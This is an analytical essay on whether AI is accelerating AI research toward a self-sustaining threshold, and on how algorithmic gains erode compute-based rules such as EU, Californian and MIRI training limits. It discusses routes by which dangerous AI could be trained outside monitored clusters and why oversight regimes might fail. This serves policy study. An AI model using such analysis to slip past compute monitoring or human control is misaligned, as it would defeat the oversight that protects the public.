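AI's effect on research so far looks gradual. If AI began to help only at a fixed level of intelligence, we would expect almost no effect until a model reached that level, then a large one. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. They may have exaggerated these gains, but if they did so about equally for each year, the steady rise is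 still evidence of gradual growth.

Anthropic's index has risen much more steeply. The company estimated that its Claude models "led" less than 1% of its AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising the work. It used its own models to make these ratings. The share can also rise steeply without a jump in Claude's abilities. If many research tasks are about equally difficult, a small improvement can let a model lead most of them at once.

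The scores of individual models show one possible jump. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, scored 5.8 points above the trend for Anthropic's earlier models. Those models had been improving by about 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model released afterwards, was only about one point above the trend, which is within the margin of error.

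Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that newer models Anthropic uses internally continue the faster trend, which makes it hard to believe that Mythos was a single step with no lasting change in pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still reach that conclusion. The internal models are also why METR estimates the acceleration at 1.9, whereas Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7.

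Anthropic has had trouble deciding whether it has passed even a much simpler threshold, a sustained doubling of its research pace. In a public report in August, it said AI had sped up its research considerably but less than twofold, and in September it again reported no sustained doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the August report in which the company's central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded twofold. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the company's main indicators.

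METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even with full access to its own data, Anthropic couldn't easily tell whether they had. Nothing dramatic happened at that point, so a regulator waiting for an obvious change would have missed it.

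### Why gradual help doesn't rule out a threshold

A process can speed up gradually and still have a critical point. Suppose each improvement people make leads, through better AI, to a second improvement half as large, which leads to a third half as large as the second, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches 2. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but it stops if people stop contributing.

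In this example, the ratio of each improvement to the one before it corresponds to k in Fermi's reactor. The table shows how much faster progress would be at several values of k if each chain of improvements finishes quickly.

| Value of k | Progress compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | no limit in the model |

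Activity in Fermi's reactor likewise leveled off after each stage until k passed 1. A doubling of Anthropic's pace is therefore compatible with a k of 0.5, halfway to a self-sustaining feedback loop. It doesn't establish that k is 0.5, since AI could also double the pace by making researchers more productive once, without each better model leading to further gains.

AI's help with research has grown gradually, which is evidence against a threshold below which AI is no help at all, but not against T. It also supports Christiano's prediction that weaker systems would speed up research before a self-sustaining one arrived. It doesn't show how far away T is. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no evidence that shortages of ideas, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident,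 because its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### The work that still needs people

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people. It can't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the work.

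OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September 2026, when it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. But a person had to step in on over half of the tasks of four to eight hours that its agents completed successfully. A success rate that includes these tasks is weak evidence of what the agents could do on their own.

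Naam, whose calculation about self-improvement assumed that intelligence gets steadily harder to increase, looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks in his essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He read the company's chart as flat. This is compatible with METR's finding, because a company's models can improve faster overall while their scores on one set of tasks stay the same. But it is a reason to ask whether faster progress on gradable tests carries over to the research that matters for T.

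In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

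Two questions are a very small sample, and both companies have released better models since. But the test separates engineering from the ability to produce research that experts accept, while a company's overall pace reflects both. If AI can do the engineering but not yet the research, a company can still get much faster by leaving the remaining judgement to its staff. Someone who runs the same model alone on a small machine doesn't have expert staff to provide that judgement.

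### A speed-up with more hardware

Anthropic's main research platform has run about 30,000 agents at once. The owner of a gaming card might run the same kind of agent, but not nearly as many. Anthropic's total compute also grew while its progress accelerated, so it is hard to infer from that speed-up what a small machine could do.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't solve the problem. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup, but training compute could still have been growing at a steady rate. If a company quadruples it every year, that growth can't explain why progress sped up, but it still contributes to each year's progress. Companies also use compute to run experiments and agents, and that use could have grown faster than before even if training compute did not.

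Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. Researchers who get more done with AI have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and the company also doubles research compute, software progress becomes twice as fast. The extra labour alone would make it only about 1.5 times as fast. AI's help accounts for less than half of the increase, well below METR's guess of 80%. Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from data on what it bought, so the argument casts doubt on METR's figure more than it corrects it.

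The two figures may also be relevant to different questions. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, AI also indirectly caused the increase in compute. An explanation of why Anthropic sped up could then reasonably attribute both effects to AI. But an estimate of what AI could do on one chip should count only the productivity gain, because the owner of a small machine can't respond to better software by buying another data centre.

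The next table applies the formula to several cases. The 12-fold gain in labour is the average that users of Anthropic's best internal model reported in the polls.

| Research labour | Research compute | Software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | unchanged | 1.5 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3.5 times | unchanged | 2 times |
| 12 times | unchanged | 3.9 times |
| 12 times | a thousandth | 0.18 times |

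The team in the last row has the full benefit these employees describe but only a thousandth of the compute, and it progresses at less than a fifth of the original pace. The formula corresponds to a σ of 1, so if thinking substitutes for experiments less well than that, the small team would progress even more slowly. Nobody has tested the formula over such a wide range, and a design that needs only small experiments might avoid this slowdown entirely.

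### How to separate the two causes

A company could get much better evidence by giving one research team a fixed number of chips for a year, to cover training, experiments and running its AI assistants. The assistants would have to count toward the limit, because otherwise the team could speed up by borrowing thousands of agents from the rest of the company. The team would also have to work without new methods that colleagues had discovered on bigger machines.

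The company could then measure how much computation the team's methods needed to reach a fixed score at the beginning and end of the year. This would measure A, the algorithmic efficiency on which the small-AI argument depends, much more directly than an index of the company's best models. A similar team without AI assistants would show how much progress people could have made by themselves.

The two explanations of Anthropic's speed-up predict different speeds for a team with AI's help but no extra chips. Suppose that software and training compute each contributed half of the company's earlier progress, as Forethought assumes, and that training compute kept growing at the old rate. The pace of software progress must then have tripled for the overall pace to double. In Greenblatt's model, this could have happened because labour and research compute both tripled, in which case a team without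 the extra chips would be about 1.8 times as fast as before. If AI's help caused the whole increase, the same team would be three times as fast, but labour would have had to grow more than sevenfold.

Anthropic may already have some of the numbers needed to tell whether the speed-up depended on extra chips. METR saw the company's historical data on algorithmic efficiency, compute in many areas and spending on agents, but Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress. McCandlish has promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. Figures for research compute and algorithmic efficiency over the same months would be enough, even if the company kept its methods secret.

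To learn about small machines, Anthropic would have to repeat the experiment with a tenth of the chips, then a hundredth. If AI sped up every team by the same factor, it would be as useful with few chips as with many, though the teams with the fewest chips might still make slow progress. If the speed-up shrank with each cut, extra thinking would make up for less and less of the missing hardware, and an AI on one chip would gain much less from its own intelligence than Anthropic has gained from AI.

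## What the argument means for limits on computing power

If better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips, a rule based only on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Governments already use training compute to identify the AI models that need the most scrutiny, and some researchers want an international ban on large training runs. How long such rules stay useful depends on how far better algorithms can replace compute (premise 3).

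### Existing rules and a proposed ban

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer then has extra duties to manage large-scale risks. The European Commission can also impose these duties on the developer of a model below that threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and New York's legislators used the same number when they passed the RAISE Act that year. None of these laws bans large training runs.

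The EU's legislators expected their threshold to go out of date. The Commission has to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Act lists algorithmic improvements as one possible reason. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

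Raising a threshold because AI is improving makes sense if regulators want to pick out the few most advanced models, since companies keep training bigger ones. But if they want to catch every model above a certain level of danger, they have to lower the threshold as methods improve. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains that an amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed many rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not those for general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine the developers of those models since August 2026.

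The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, wants much stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building an AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models, including those trained above the new limit.

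MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limit is so low. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about $1 million, and several models already exceed it. But nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, and MIRI admits it is gambling that existing methods would need more than its limit allows. MIRI would rather limit what an AI can do, but developers can measure that only after training, when it might be too late. They can estimate compute before training, and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips.

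### How quickly a threshold decays

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Better methods make both conditions less likely to hold.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous AI would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. The table shows how many years would pass before someone could train such an AI while staying under each limit.

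| Line | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York) | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 10^22 FLOP (MIRI's monitoring) | 10.5 | 6.4 | 2.8 |

A lower threshold lasts longer, but each tenfold cut adds only about two years at the slowest rate and seven months at the fastest. A lower threshold also restricts many more harmless models.

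MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to do 10^24 FLOP, long enough that inspectors might notice. If methods became 1,000 times as efficient, the same chips could get the same result in about 18 hours. Running at full speed, one H100 would need 12 days, and the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate would need about four and a half months.

Governments could keep lowering the limits. Under Scher and colleagues' full draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Lower limits would require governments to monitor smaller clusters. If the limit of 16 H100s were cut 3-fold each year, it would fall below one chip after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor ordinary home computers and think it would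 be wrong to try.

A limit on training also does little once a dangerous model exists, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Barnett adds that anyone who has the model's files can easily copy them, and a government couldn't prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. He therefore thinks governments have to keep anyone from training such a model. He would also prevent the training of models that can speed up AI research, even if they can't do great harm themselves, so he would place the limit below T, if T exists.

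### Why small machines might gain less

The table assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress depends on using more compute. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so researchers who compare models from different years are also comparing different scales.

We can estimate the effect with the earlier illustration, in which a new method's advantage grows as C^0.25. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the advantage at the frontier grows by 42% a year even if nobody has a new idea. Someone whose computer stays the same size doesn't get this benefit, so if the measured gain is 3-fold a year, they get only about 2.1-fold, and a 1,000-fold gain takes them 9.3 years instead of 6.3.

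The true delay could be much longer. Tadepalli used Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate that gains independent of scale came to only about 10% a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gain would take more than seventy years. But the 10% figure covers only the main training run of language models, and small models have also improved through distillation and better training after that run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that these methods let developers improve a model without crossing a compute threshold.

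A cap on training would remove part of this benefit too. Without new large models to learn from, developers of small models could only distill the existing ones. This would help them catch up with today's best models but is unlikely to take them far beyond. A cap might therefore stay effective for longer than the historical rates suggest, because those rates come from a period without caps.

### What compute limits can still do

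People who defend compute limits only have to show that the first dangerous AI will probably need a large machine, even if later ones might not. So far, developers have first built powerful models on huge clusters and made them smaller afterwards. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make almost all the best chips, so governments can find most of the machines that matter. A commenter on MIRI's post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, would be enough to train a superintelligence. The commenter argued that nobody could enforce a limit that low, so we should plan on the assumption that we won't have to.

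Defenders also argue that a limit would slow the search for better methods, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this claim on 36 innovations used to build two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much compute the original researchers had used in their experiments for each innovation, then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps.

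Even a cap of eight H100s, or of the compute used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic advances. A quarter of the advances needed almost no computation, though testing some of them required many chips. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. MIRI would start monitoring only at 250 times that amount of computation.

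Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Still, losing half of all innovations could matter. If each contributed equally and their effects multiplied, a gain of 3-fold a year would fall to about 1.7-fold, and a 1,000-fold gain would take about 12.6 years, twice as long as before. The real effect might be smaller, because researchers with less compute would design cheaper experiments. It might also be larger, because Barnett counted only published work, which leaves out failed experiments and many of the later tests that showed an idea worked at scale.

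The compute used to develop an innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If this continued until 2028, a typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP to develop, the level at which MIRI's ban begins. Caps might then slow research more than they would have in the past. But researchers probably used some of the extra compute because they had it, not because they needed it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that compute limits slow research, but not that they slow it enough by themselves.

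### Restricting research as well

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares conclude that governments should both limit chips and ban research into more powerful algorithms. In *Why a research ban?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that one paper from 2017 set off the boom in language models. A few more such breakthroughs might let people train a dangerous AI on ordinary computers. Limits on hardware would then have to become very intrusive, and would fail sooner.

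Scher and colleagues have similar reasons for including research restrictions in their agreement. Steady progress would give governments at least some warning, because they could see the threshold becoming less effective each year, but a sudden advance might not. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues also worry about entirely different kinds of AI that need far less computing power, the possibility Byrnes takes most seriously.

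To enforce the restrictions, governments would keep a list of approved methods and check that monitored training runs used nothing else. A new method would be a sign that somebody had broken the rules. Governments would also interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

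Yudkowsky and Soares guess that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. They admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. No evidence supports the 99.9% figure, and the remaining 0.1% could matter a great deal if one good idea were enough. But even an imperfect ban could help, because a lone researcher with no colleagues, funding or large computers would probably make much slower progress than a whole industry.

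Banning research would have considerable drawbacks. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they want to ban only work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines monitoring. That work might be hard to separate from other research, because a faster way to train a language model might also help train a model for studying proteins. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that governments might refuse to let inspectors see secret programmes.

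A research ban also works only if AI cannot do the research itself. If a model could find better algorithms while running on a few chips, interviewing human researchers would achieve little. So a ban would have to start before AI reached T, perhaps well before. If METR is right that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress, there may be little time left to introduce one.

### The hardware gap

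Some people worry that strict limits could make things worse. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a post on LessWrong, argues that there is a smallest machine that can run an AGI and a smallest machine that can run an ethical one. An ethical AI has to check, for example, whether other beings are using some matter before taking it. An AI that doesn't care can skip this step, so it can probably run on a smaller machine. If governments set a hardware limit between the two sizes, every AGI that fits under the limit will be unethical.

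The post concedes that the gap might not exist, because any AGI might work out ethics more or less automatically, or ethics might be easy to add. One could also object that the extra machinery might be tiny, since people who care about others don't need noticeably larger brains than people who don't.

One commenter replied that if a limit is high enough to allow superintelligence, we are dead anyway, so it doesn't matter whether the limit also allows an ethical one. The writer answered that it does matter if we have, say, a 10% chance of surviving a randomly created superintelligence. The commenter thought the chance was infinitesimal, because hardly any possible minds would be safe.

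Another objection was that the gap between the hardware needed for an ethical AGI and for an unethical one depends on what people know. Today an ethical AGI might need a thousand times as much hardware, or be impossible to build at any size. If researchers understood the inside of AI systems better, it might need only twice as much, and a ban could give them time to learn. The writer replied that by the smallest machine he meant a physical limit that holds whatever technology people use, but conceded that this definition makes the limit hard to determine.

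Another problem is that the argument covers only how likely an AGI is to be unethical if somebody builds one, but a limit also makes it less likely that anybody will. Suppose that without a limit there is a 50% chance that somebody builds an AGI, and a 90% chance that it is unethical if they do, so the overall chance of an unethical AGI is 45%. If a limit cuts the chance of any AGI to 10%, the overall chance of an unethical one is at most 10%, even if every AGI built under the limit is unethical. In this example, the limit makes us less safe only if the chance that somebody builds an AGI stays above 45%.

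The post also misdescribes MIRI's proposal as a restriction on hardware above certain sizes. MIRI would allow larger clusters in monitored facilities and would mainly restrict training. An ethical AGI that needed a large machine could still run on one if the coalition approved it. The hardware gap is a better argument against a permanent ban on powerful computers than against a monitored pause.

### Building AI sooner to use up the hardware

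Other people have argued against delay because of the hardware overhang. They say that if developers build AI as early as possible, the most intelligent systems will need most of the world's computing power to run. No single breakthrough could then suddenly release thousands of very fast AIs, and society would have time to adapt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in 2023.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* argues that an AI that takes up much of the world's hardware might find better algorithms, after which the same hardware could run a thousand AIs. It also argues that people don't learn to align AI just by building more of it.

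The reply also points out that Altman later rushed to build far more computing hardware, which would increase any overhang. This is a fair criticism of Altman, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. A better reason to reject the argument is that it conflicts with premise 3. If the world's chips are all running a program with an A of 1 and somebody discovers one with an A of 1,000, a huge overhang appears immediately. Building early prevents this only if few large improvements are left to find, and early developers have had less time to find them.

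The argument does point to a weakness in limits on training. Under MIRI's agreement, data centres could go on running existing models, so a country that decided to break the rules would still have the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it might then build a superintelligence before others could intervene. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would have to give up many of the AI systems they already use.
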